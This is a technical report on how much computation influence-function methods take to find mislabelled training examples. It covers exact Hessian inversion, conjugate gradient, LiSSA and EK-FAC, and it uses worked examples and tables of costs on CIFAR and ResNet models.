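# The computational cost of influence-function methods for finding mislabelled training examples

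## Influence scores for finding wrong labels, and how their cost is counted

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique to modern machine learning, where one of its main uses is finding training examples with wrong labels. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs that people have marked "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Ranking the examples by influence score lets a person check the most suspicious labels first. The amount of computation this takes varies enormously between versions of the method, mostly because they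 handle one very large matrix differently.

Training on wrong labels makes a network less accurate. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 92.92% of the test images correctly when trained on the original labels, but only 77.69% when trained on the noisiest of their human-made label sets. Neural networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and memorise the wrong labels later. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, let training run until their networks reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels, at which point a wrong label no longer stands out in the model's predictions.

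The direct way to measure how one example affects a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and comparing the results. For n examples this takes n trainings. Li and colleagues needed about six minutes to train a small image model on three quarters of a CIFAR training set, and at that rate 50,000 retrainings would take one graphics processor about 200 days. The results would also be unreliable because, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, they depend heavily on the randomness of each training run and tend to miss effects that examples have only as a group.

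### The influence formula

Influence functions replace the n retrainings with a calculation at the parameters that training has already found. The influence of training example i on a reference set, usually a validation set with trusted labels, is

influence(i) = − uᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the per-example gradient, the list of derivatives of example i's loss with respect to each of the p parameters. The vector u is the sum of these gradients over the reference examples. H is the Hessian, the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the damping, a small positive number added to the diagonal of H to make the resulting matrix invertible.

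The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Extra weight on example i pushes the parameters in the direction opposite to gᵢ. The inverse matrix converts this push into a displacement, which is small in directions where the loss curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by u gives the resulting change in the reference loss. Removing an example changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in reference loss after removal is −influence(i)/n.

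From here on, this report uses Koh and Liang's sign convention, in which a positive influence marks a harmful example, so a wrong label should score high. Other papers differ. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, score the effect of removal, drop the minus sign and look for the most negative values. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, keep the minus sign but still call negative scores detrimental, which contradicts Koh and Liang's derivation. Their detector is unaffected because it looks for unusual gradients and does not depend on the sign, but someone who copies the formula could inspect the wrong end of the list.

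Two variants matter for computational cost. Self-influence replaces u with gᵢ, so it measures an example's effect on its own loss and needs no trusted reference set. The signed formula would always give a negative score here, because giving an example more weight lowers its loss, so people usually drop the minus sign and treat large values as suspicious. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that large values are suspicious because the rest of the data supports a typical example, whereas the model has to adjust specifically to fit a mislabelled one. The Hessian-free variant replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves −uᵀgᵢ, the negative dot product of two gradients.

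The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks rarely satisfy this, so damping is almost always used. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, adds 10⁻⁵ times the identity. Yang and colleagues note that the matrix may have no inverse if λ is too small, while a very large λ makes the inverse behave like the identity, so the Hessian no longer affects the ranking.

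How much these violations matter depends on what the scores are used for. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) cites earlier findings that influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Influence functions come closer to measuring how the model responds when an optimiser raises one example's loss while keeping the parameters and the other predictions near their trained values. That may be good enough for finding wrong labels, since only the order of the scores matters.

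### A two-parameter example

Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = wx + c from a single number x and outputs +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. Its loss on an example is half the squared difference between f(x) and the label. The true label is the sign of x. The training set has two examples at each of x = −3, −1, 1 and 3, and one of the two at x = 1 is mislabelled −1. Least squares gives w = 0.35 and c = −0.25. With correct labels, it would give w = 0.4 and c = 0.

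The gradient of an example is its error, f minus the label, times (x, 1). For the example with the wrong label, f is 0.1 and the error is 1.1, so the gradient is (1.1, 1.1). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 5 (the mean of x²) and 1, so it needs no damping. The reference set contains x = 2 with label +1 and x = −2 with label −1. Their gradients are (−1.1, −0.55) and (−0.1, 0.05), which sum to u = (−1.2, −0.5).

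For the wrong label, then:

- validation-based influence: 1.2 × 1.1 / 5 + 0.5 × 1.1 / 1 = 0.814
- with the identity in place of the inverse Hessian: 1.2 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.87
- self-influence: 1.1² / 5 + 1.1² / 1 = 1.452

| x | Label | Gradient | Validation-based influence | With the identity | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (two examples) | −1 | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.066 | 0.93 | 0.252 |
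| −1 (two examples) | −1 | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.104 | −0.28 | 0.192 |
| 1 | −1, wrong | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.814 | 1.87 | 1.452 |
| 1 | +1 | (−0.9, −0.9) | −0.666 | −1.53 | 0.972 |
| 3 (two examples) | +1 | (−0.6, −0.2) | −0.244 | −0.82 | 0.112 |

All three scores rank the wrong label first, but by different margins. With the Hessian, the runner-up gets 13% of the wrong label's score. With the identity, the correctly labelled examples at x = −3 get 50% of it, because their large slope gradient is not divided by the curvature of 5. The scores of the examples at x = −1 also change sign. With self-influence, the correct label at x = 1 gets two thirds of the wrong label's score, because the two examples contradict each other and, without a reference set, the calculation uses less information to distinguish them.

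This problem is also small enough to check the formula by retraining. The formula predicts that deleting the wrong label will lower the reference loss by 0.814/8, or about 0.102. Refitting the line to the other seven examples lowers it by 0.089.

### Four stages and the symbols for their cost

On a real network the same calculation has four stages, and published costs often cover only some of them.

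The first stage is computing gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each of the n training and v reference examples. The second stage is preparing the curvature, which means doing whatever the method requires with H. Inverting H is infeasible for a large network, so most Hessian-based methods approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product (H + λI)⁻¹u. The vector u is the same for every training example, so one product serves the whole training set. Self-influence needs a separate product for each example because its vector changes. Hessian-free methods skip the second stage.

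The third step is scoring, which takes one dot product of length p per example. The last step is ranking the scores, after which the user acts on the result. Sorting 50,000 numbers takes almost no time, but removing the examples suspected of being mislabelled and retraining requires a full training run.

Reported running times depend on which stages are included. Yang and colleagues leave the gradient stage out of their table of running times because, they say, the gradients are readily available from training. A user who starts with only a trained model has to compute them. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human label errors, Yang and colleagues report 61 seconds for the reference gradient and 4 seconds for the training gradients, compared with 0.03 seconds for Hessian-free scoring.

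Big-O notation describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. A method takes O(np) operations if, for large enough n and p, the number stays below some fixed multiple of n times p. Doubling the number of examples, n, then doubles the bound. The notation leaves out the fixed multiple, so one O(np) method can in practice take a hundred times as many operations as another.

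| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | training examples to score |
| v | reference examples |
| p | parameters for which the method takes gradients |
| k | checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) or ensemble members (several models whose scores the method averages) |
| J | iterations of a solver that approaches the inverse-Hessian-vector product step by step |
| b | examples per batch, the group that the hardware processes together |
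| d | dimensions left after a projection compresses each gradient from p numbers |

Scoring against the summed reference gradient takes O(np) operations. Computing a separate score for every pair of training and reference examples takes O(nvp), and repeating either computation at k checkpoints multiplies the number of operations by k.

Influence methods also use memory, which operation counts don't measure. In Chhabra and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100N, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10N, the gradients form a table of 50,000 rows and 51,200 columns. At four bytes per number, the table takes up about 10 gigabytes, enough to strain many graphics cards even though the arithmetic on it is light. Wall-clock time, the elapsed time of a run on stated hardware, depends on the operation count, memory use, and how well the program keeps the processor busy.

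Those 51,200 columns cover only the last layer of the network. The whole of ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, roughly 400 times as many. The choice of layers therefore changes the amount of computation by a factor of about 400 for a method that scales with p, and about 170,000 for one that scales with p². PapersCHOOSE different layers. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* takes gradients and the Hessian for the final two layers of a small network, while Li and colleagues use one set of weights in each of the last four blocks. Because p can refer to any of these sets or to every parameter in the model, two running times are comparable only when p is defined the same way in both. A smaller p doesn't reduce all of the computation, since even last-layer gradients require a forward pass through the entire network for each example.

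### How researchers test the rankings

The usual test starts from a training set whose wrong labels are known, in the simplest version because the experimenter introduced them. Zhu and Cangelosi changed 10% of the labels at random, retrained, ranked the examples by self-influence and counted how many of the changed labels appeared in the top 10% to 50% of the list. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a training set of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 5% to 40% symmetric noise, meaning a corrupted label is equally likely to become any of the other classes. The record of which labels are wrong is used only to grade the ranking. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of the labels of a single class to imitate annotators biased against one group, and found nearly 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten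 digits.

Recall is the share of the wrong labels that a method finds, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the data someone had to inspect. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), checking the top 20% of MNIST examples by self-influence uncovers over 80% of the wrong labels, whereas checking a random 20% would uncover about 20%. Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. It needs no cut-off, and guessing gives 0.5 while a perfect ranking gives 1. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) compares methods by AUC.

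Plain detection accuracy is harder to interpret. Chhabra and colleagues report that several influence methods reach 82% on a synthetic set of 250 examples, 20 of which have wrong labels. If that figure counts all 250 examples, a method that flagged nothing would reach 92%.

Many papers instead remove the suspected examples, retrain, and report accuracy on clean test data. This is closer to what a user wants, but it can disagree with detection accuracy. On the same synthetic set, two of Chhabra and colleagues' detectors identified wrong labels with 98% accuracy, yet removing the examples they flagged lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%. Removing those flagged by a third detector, which was 96% accurate, raised test accuracy to 96%. The result also depends on how many examples are removed. Yang and colleagues remove 5% of the training set. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, that is 2,500 images,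 while about 20,100 are mislabelled, so even a perfect ranking could remove only one wrong label in eight. Their best method raised accuracy from 85.66% to 86.50%. Li and colleagues removed everything their detector flagged and gained 11.5 points on average over 22 noisy settings. The two studies used different networks and partly different data, but differences between methods are bound to look small when few examples are removed.

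*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) explicitly states an assumption behind every test of validation-based influence: wrong labels raise the loss on a clean validation set. Running times do not include the work of obtaining that clean set.

Wei and colleagues built CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain human labelling errors instead of artificial ones. For CIFAR-10N, paid workers relabelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The "aggregate" label set uses the majority vote, and 9.03% of its labels are wrong. "Random 1" uses the first worker's label, and 17.23% are wrong. "Worst" uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40.21% are wrong. CIFAR-100N has one worker per image, and 40.20% of its labels are wrong.

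Human errors harm a model more than random flips because people confuse things that look alike. About a quarter or more of the truck labels go to automobiles, or the reverse. When Wei and colleagues generated artificial errors with the same class-to-class rates as the "worst" set, the standard network scored 9 points higher than on the human errors. Errors between similar classes are also harder to detect. With 1,000 species of plants and animals, Li and colleagues recovered 97% of the labels they had moved to a random species, but 49% of those they had moved to a related one. Some of the recorded errors are debatable. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish" but which the workers tended to label "man". A detector that doesn't flag "man" as an error in these photographs loses recall.

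## Cost by analysis: exact inversion and iterative solvers

The most direct way to evaluate the influence formula is to form the whole Hessian and invert it. Koh and Liang give the operation count as O(np² + p³). Forming the matrix takes O(np²) operations, because each of the n examples contributes p² second derivatives to the average, and inverting it takes O(p³). The matrix also requires enough memory to store p² numbers.

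### Where exact inversion is affordable

Koh and Liang consider that this requires too much computation for deep networks with millions of parameters, and Zhu and Cangelosi call the storage infeasible at that size. Both are right about whole networks, but people looking for wrong labels often take gradients for the last layer only, which requires much less computation and storage. The table assumes 50,000 training examples, four bytes per number and a graphics processor that sustains 10¹³ operations per second, a round figure for current hardware. It ignores constant factors.

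| | Last layer, 512 features, 10 classes | Last layer, 512 features, 100 classes | Whole ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5,120 | 51,200 | about 21 million |
| Forming H (np²) | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Inverting H (p³) | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.3 × 10²¹ |
| Storing H (4p² bytes) | 105 megabytes | 10.5 gigabytes | 1.8 petabytes |
| Time at 10¹³ operations per second | 0.15 seconds | 27 seconds | 29 years |

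Exact inversion is trivial for ten classes. For a hundred, it takes a large graphics card and perhaps a few minutes, since real programs run slower than the assumed speed and may need eight-byte numbers for accuracy, which doubles the memory. For the whole network, both memory and time make it infeasible, and memory is the tighter limit. An 80-gigabyte card can hold a Hessian stored in four-byte numbers for up to about 140,000 parameters, less than 1% of those in ResNet-34.

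Forming the matrix is also simpler for a last layer than for a deep network. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's second derivatives depend only on its 512 features and its predicted class probabilities, so computing them takes one forward pass per example. The loss has no negative curvature in these parameters, but it is flat in some directions, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. The matrix therefore still needs damping.

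"Exact" here means that the formula is computed exactly for the chosen parameters. A last-layer Hessian treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it leaves out how the earlier layers would respond to a change in the data. This is correct if those layers were frozen during training, as in one of Koh and Liang's image experiments. Otherwise, the calculation covers only how the last layer would respond if the earlier layers stayed fixed.

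Koh and Liang's main accuracy test was small enough for exact inversion. It used logistic regression on MNIST with 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters, so the Hessian would take up about 250 megabytes. The methods they introduced matter for larger models, whose Hessians are too large to store.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Iterative solvers approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, and this does not require having H as a table.

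The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A program can therefore multiply H by a vector z if it shifts the parameters a small distance δ along z, recomputes the gradient, subtracts the old gradient and divides by δ. In the two-parameter example, increasing the slope w by 0.01 changes the gradient of the average loss by (0.05, 0). Dividing by 0.01 gives (5, 0), the first column of the Hessian. Automatic differentiation gives the same result without the rounding error of a finite shift. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with z, and differentiates the result.

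A Hessian-vector product for one example takes the same order of time as a gradient, typically O(p) according to Koh and Liang. The product with the full Hessian takes O(np). O(p) underestimates the time for convolutional layers, which apply each weight at many positions in the image. A Hessian-vector product also has a larger constant factor than a gradient. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) use three forward passes and one backward pass per product. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, each product takes about 1.7 times as long as a gradient.

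The solvers below reduce memory use even more than they reduce computing time. They store only a handful of vectors with one entry per parameter, plus the working memory of an ordinary backward pass. For ResNet-34, each of these vectors takes 84 megabytes, compared with 1.8 petabytes for the matrix.

### One solve for the whole reference set

Write A for the damped Hessian H + λI. Validation-based influence needs A⁻¹ multiplied by each reference gradient, summed over the v reference examples. Because multiplication by a matrix is linear, adding the gradients first and multiplying once gives the same answer. The calculation is then:

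1. Compute u, the summed reference gradient, at a cost of O(vp).
2. Solve As = u for s, once.
3. Compute −sᵀgᵢ for each of the n training examples, at a cost of O(np).

In the two-parameter example, s is (−0.24, −0.5). The mislabelled point has gradient (1.1, 1.1), so its score is 0.24 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.814, as before.

The number of reference examples therefore adds to the computation and need not multiply it. With 50,000 training examples, 1,000 reference examples and a solver that uses 15,000 single-example Hessian-vector products, the summed calculation takes about 66,000p operations. Solving separately for every reference example and scoring every pair takes about 65 million p operations, nearly a thousand times as many. Many papers describe the method for one test example at a time because separate scores help explain why the model got a particular image wrong. Finding wrong labels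 requires only the total, although this shortcut doesn't work for self-influence.

The final step doesn't require storing n gradients either. The product sᵀgᵢ is the rate at which example i's loss changes as the parameters move along s, so two forward passes with slightly shifted parameters are enough to estimate it.

### Conjugate gradient

Solving As = u is equivalent to finding the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function ½sᵀAs − uᵀs, provided that A has positive curvature in every direction. Conjugate gradient, a standard method for such problems, goes downhill along a sequence of directions chosen so that each new step does not undo the progress of the earlier ones:

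1. Start with s = 0. Set the residual r, the part of u still unexplained, to u, and set the search direction d to r.
2. Compute q = Ad. This takes a Hessian-vector product over all n examples.
3. Set the step length α to rᵀr divided by dᵀq. Add αd to s and subtract αq from r.
4. Set the new direction to r + βd, where β is the new value of rᵀr divided by the old one. Return to step 2.

On the two-parameter example, the first iteration gives s ≈ (−0.27, −0.11) and the second gives exactly (−0.24, −0.5). In general, the method needs at most p iterations to reach the solution in exact arithmetic. Each iteration takes O(np) time, so J iterations take O(Jnp), and running all p would take as long as forming the Hessian. The method is worthwhile because a good approximation usually needs far fewer than p iterations.

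Implementation details can double the computation. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues) gives pseudocode that recomputes the residual from scratch in every iteration, which takes a second pass over the data. Updating the residual as in step 3 avoids this. Both versions have the same O(Jnp) bound.

### LiSSA

A full pass over the data per iteration is slow when n is large, so Koh and Liang also used LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm), which processes only a few examples at a time. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) had introduced LiSSA for training models.

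LiSSA rests on a series for the inverse. For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and with a = 0.5 the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. The same series works for a matrix whose eigenvalues, its curvatures along its own principal directions, all lie in that range. Multiplying A by a small enough step size η brings them into it. Instead of adding up matrix powers, LiSSA updates a vector:

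sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + η(u − Ãⱼsⱼ₋₁)

Here Ãⱼ is the damped Hessian of a random batch of b examples, drawn afresh at each iteration. Each iteration multiplies the current vector by Ãⱼ, subtracts the result from u, and adds a fraction η of the difference to the vector. This takes O(bp) operations, so a solve of J iterations takes O(Jbp) operations and O(p) memory. Computing the gradients and scores brings the total for validation-based influence to O((n + v + Jb)p) operations.

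Many papers, including Zhu and Cangelosi's, write the recursion without η in front of u. It then converges to A⁻¹u/η, so the program has to multiply the result by η at the end. Omitting this step makes every score wrong by the same factor, which doesn't affect the ranking.

If η is too large, the recursion diverges. The curvatures in the two-parameter example are 5 and 1. With η = 1, the error in the first coordinate is multiplied by 1 − 5 = −4 at every step. With η = 0.2 and the full Hessian in place of random batches, the first coordinate is exact after one step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 20% per step and takes 21 steps to fall below 1%. The basic difficulty with LiSSA is that the sharpest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction then determines how many steps are needed.

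With one randomly drawn example per step and η = 0.2, the average over many runs still converges to the correct s, but a single run keeps fluctuating around it with a typical error of 0.78, which is larger than the length of s (0.55). More steps don't reduce this error, because each random draw adds new noise. Averaging 100 independent runs would reduce it to about 0.08.

Koh and Liang averaged r runs of this kind. On their MNIST model, ten runs of 5,000 single-example steps accurately reproduced the effects of actual retraining, even though they sampled only 50,000 examples in total from a training set of 55,000. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential points. Koh and Liang concluded that a total number of samples proportional to n is enough, so the solve would take about as much computation as one pass over the data. However, their evidence comes from a convex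 model with 7,840 parameters, for which exact inversion was also possible.

### How curvature, damping and batch size set the number of iterations

J depends mainly on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Fisher and colleagues count the single-example Hessian-vector products that different solvers need, assuming a convex loss. They define κ using the largest curvature of any single example. Up to logarithmic factors, conjugate gradient needs n√κ products. Stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill using random examples, needs κ products plus a noise term inversely proportional to the allowed squared error. They also prove that LiSSA is the same algorithm as stochastic gradient descent on the bowl-shaped function above, given the same starting point and random draws, so the count for stochastic gradient descent also applies to LiSSA.

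With n = 50,000 and κ = 10,000, the formulas give 5 million products for conjugate gradient and 10,000 for LiSSA, excluding LiSSA's noise term. LiSSA is therefore attractive for a rough answer. For a precise one, the noise term dominates LiSSA's total, because halving the squared error doubles that term, while conjugate gradient needs only a few more iterations.

SVRG, a hybrid that corrects the noise with occasional full passes over the data, needs (n + κ) products up to logarithmic factors. Fisher and colleagues argue that its extra precision is often wasted, because influence scores computed from a finite sample are already uncertain estimates for the wider population. When they fine-tuned a language model to answer factual questions, SVRG and plain stochastic gradient descent had similar total errors. This argument applies only partly to label cleaning, where the user wants scores for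 one training set, not a population. A rough solve may still rank the examples well enough.

Where a neural network's loss has negative curvature, the quadratic function that LiSSA tries to minimise has no minimum, and LiSSA's error grows at every step. One remedy is to make the damping larger in magnitude than the most negative curvature. Koh and Liang used damping of λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not finished training, and their predictions still had a 0.86 correlation with the results of retraining. Klochkov and Liu instead use the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters and never has negative curvature. For a network's last layer, it is identical to the ordinary Hessian.

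With this substitute, Klochkov and Liu derive settings for LiSSA from two properties of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue λmax and its trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues:

- The step size should be about 1/(λmax + λ).
- The batch should have at least C times the trace divided by λmax examples, where C is a constant they set to 2.
- The number of steps should be a small multiple of 1/(ηλ). They use 2/(ηλ).

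The batch requirement contradicts the common practice of using one example per step. A small enough step size guarantees that the average over many runs converges. But Klochkov and Liu construct a classification problem where the expected squared error of a run still grows without limit because the batches are too small. They also ran LiSSA on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with batches of 200, 100 and 10. For batches of 10, they averaged ten runs to use as much data as the batch of 100. The scores still settled more slowly, so averaging many small-batch runs is not equivalent to using larger batches.

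They measured the two properties on five trained models and calculated settings for λ = 5:

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Minimum batch | Steps | Products per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 100 images | 150 | 15,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 87 images | 200 | 17,400 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 30 tokens | 500 | 15,000 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 50 tokens | 1,000 | 50,000 |
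| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 200 tokens | 2,000 | 400,000 |

The last column multiplies batch size by steps. For the three language models, it counts tokens, the word fragments they process. Klochkov and Liu print a minimum batch of 5 for ResNet-50, but their formula gives 87 from their measurements and reproduces their other four values. The number of steps grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Mistral has over 600 times as many parameters as ResNet-18 but takes 13 times as many steps. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of eight in products per solve, so p alone predicts Jb poorly.

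With these settings, LiSSA needs 15,000 products for ResNet-18, less than a third of one pass over the 50,000 training images. But the number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping λ. With the damping of 0.01 that Koh and Liang used for their small network, the same formula gives about 67,000 steps and 6.7 million products, or 133 passes. LiSSA would then lose most of its advantage over conjugate gradient, which would need on the order of √27,000, or about 160, passes because the condition number of the damped matrix would be about 27,000.

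Raising the damping λ until LiSSA converges quickly also moves the scores towards the Hessian-free ones, because high damping removes most of the Hessian's effect. Up to a common factor, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient's component along a direction of curvature c by λ/(c + λ), so components are nearly unchanged where c is far below λ and suppressed where it is far above. The trace of ResNet-18's matrix is about 14,500, so at most about 2,900 of its 11 million directions can have a curvature above 5. Along all the others, damping of 5 shrinks the gradient by at most half. The few high-curvature directions can still matter, because gradients tend to be large along them.

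### What "linear in p" leaves out

One step of LiSSA on one example takes O(p) time. Agarwal and colleagues proved this for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, where the Hessian for an example is a number times the outer product of its input vector with itself, so multiplying a vector by it takes one dot product and one rescaling. For other models, their bound has p² in place of p. Koh and Liang reduced this to p by using automatic differentiation, which requires running the network forwards and backwards at every step.

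The number of steps depends on κ, which the description "linear time" leaves out. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues requires at least 2κ ln(4κ) steps per run, or about 1,200 for κ = 100 and 16,600 for κ = 1,000. The number of averaged runs it requires also grows with κ², so the total number of steps grows roughly as κ³. This is probably too pessimistic, since a single run was often enough in their experiments, and they conjecture that a constant number suffices. Even so, they found that faster first-order methods outperformed LiSSA when κ was very large. In a 2025 review of the field, Zhu and Cangelosi put the usual requirement at hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products.

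The O(Jbp) bound also excludes the computation needed to find working values of η, b and J. Koh and Liang tune the scale until the recursion converges, and every failed attempt requires another solve. Klochkov and Liu's formulas replace this search with measurements, but these can take more computation than the solve. To estimate the largest eigenvalue for an image network, they suggest multiplying the matrix by about 5,000 random vectors and averaging each product over 5,000 images. That makes about 25 million single-image products, more than 1,600 times as many as the ResNet-18 solve uses. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies one random vector by the matrix and rescales it, usually gives a usable estimate in a few dozen products.

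## Cost by analysis: structured, low-rank and projected curvature

Iterative solvers use the true Hessian but need repeated passes through the network. The methods below replace the Hessian with a matrix that has a simpler structure and takes far less computation to invert. Most of the computation then goes into preparing this matrix, and the accuracy of the scores depends on how closely it approximates the Hessian.

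### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of a linear layer. Suppose a layer has N_i inputs and N_o outputs, so its weight matrix W has p = N_iN_o entries. For one example, let a be the vector of inputs and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs Wa. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is δaᵀ. Each of its N_iN_o entries is one element of δ times one element of a, so the whole gradient is determined by only N_i + N_o numbers.

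The Gauss–Newton Hessian of the layer is the average, over examples, of the flattened gradient times its own transpose. This holds for the usual classification losses, provided that the program draws the labels for these gradients at random from the model's own predictions. Because of the product structure, each example contributes aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, so an N_i-by-N_i and an N_o-by-N_o matrix give a p-by-p one. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced the decisive approximation, K-FAC, as a way to speed up training. It replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

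average of (aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting two small matrices is enough. Adding λ to the diagonal for damping destroys this product form, but the damped matrix can still be inverted using the eigendecompositions A = Q_AΛ_AQ_Aᵀ and S = Q_SΛ_SQ_Sᵀ, which take on the order of N_i³ + N_o³ operations to compute. The Kronecker products of the columns of Q_A and Q_S are the p eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, and damping adds λ to the curvature along each one.

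K-FAC takes these p curvatures to be products of the eigenvalues in Λ_A and Λ_S. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed measuring them instead. A program passes over the data a second time, rotates each gradient into the new directions and averages the square of each entry. This gives a table Λ of N_o by N_i curvatures. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, written as an N_o-by-N_i matrix V, the program then takes three steps:

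1. Rotate: compute Q_SᵀVQ_A.
2. Divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ.
3. Rotate back: multiply by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

The four matrix multiplications take on the order of N_i²N_o + N_iN_o² operations, or p(N_i + N_o). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which brought EK-FAC to large language models, compares this with backpropagation, which takes on the order of p operations per example. Applying the inverse once therefore takes about as much work as running a batch of N_i + N_o examples through the layer.

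A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. For 50,000 examples and four-byte numbers, the costs are:

| | Exact inversion | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting curvature | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Inverting or decomposing | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Applying the inverse to one gradient | 10¹² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Memory | 4 terabytes | 12 megabytes |

At 10¹³ operations per second, exact inversion alone would take 28 hours. The eigendecompositions would take a fraction of a millisecond by this count, or a few milliseconds if the constant factor it omits is twenty.

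EK-FAC saves less when a layer's input and output sizes differ greatly. It stores N_i² + N_o² + N_iN_o numbers per layer, or N_i/N_o + N_o/N_i + 1 times the number of weights. This ratio is 3 for a square layer but 52 for a last layer with 512 features and 10 classes, where exact inversion was already trivial. In the largest convolutional layers of ResNet-34, each output depends on 512 channels at nine positions, so N_i is 4,608, N_o is 512, and the ratio is about 10. The factors for the whole network still fit in about a gigabyte.

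EK-FAC is inaccurate because it uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, ignores curvature between layers, and averages inputs and output gradients separately. Averaging separately is exact if the two are unrelated. In the two-parameter example, A is diagonal with entries 5 and 1 and S is 1, so A ⊗ S reproduces the Hessian. In a classifier the two are usually related, because a confident prediction has a small output gradient. Suppose half the examples have a² = 4 and δ² = 0, and the other half have a² = δ² = 1. The true average of a²δ² is 0.5, but the product of the averages is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The eigenvalue correction would compute the 0.5 directly. In larger layers, the correction adjusts the curvature along each direction but doesn't change the directions. Convolutional layers and transformers need further assumptions, because they use the same weights at many positions and each gradient is a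 sum of products.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that EK-FAC is provably at least as close to the Gauss–Newton matrix as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared errors in the entries. EK-FAC can still be a poor approximation, however. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separated the approximations and compared the resulting scores with actual retraining. Kronecker factorisation within layers harmed the scores most, and the eigenvalue correction only partly reduced the harm. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound that depends only on the fitted eigenvalues, and conclude that EK-FAC is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. Their derivation assumes that the true matrix has exactly the same eigenvectors as the approximation, so it leaves out the error from incorrect eigenvectors, which the eigenvalue correction can't fix.

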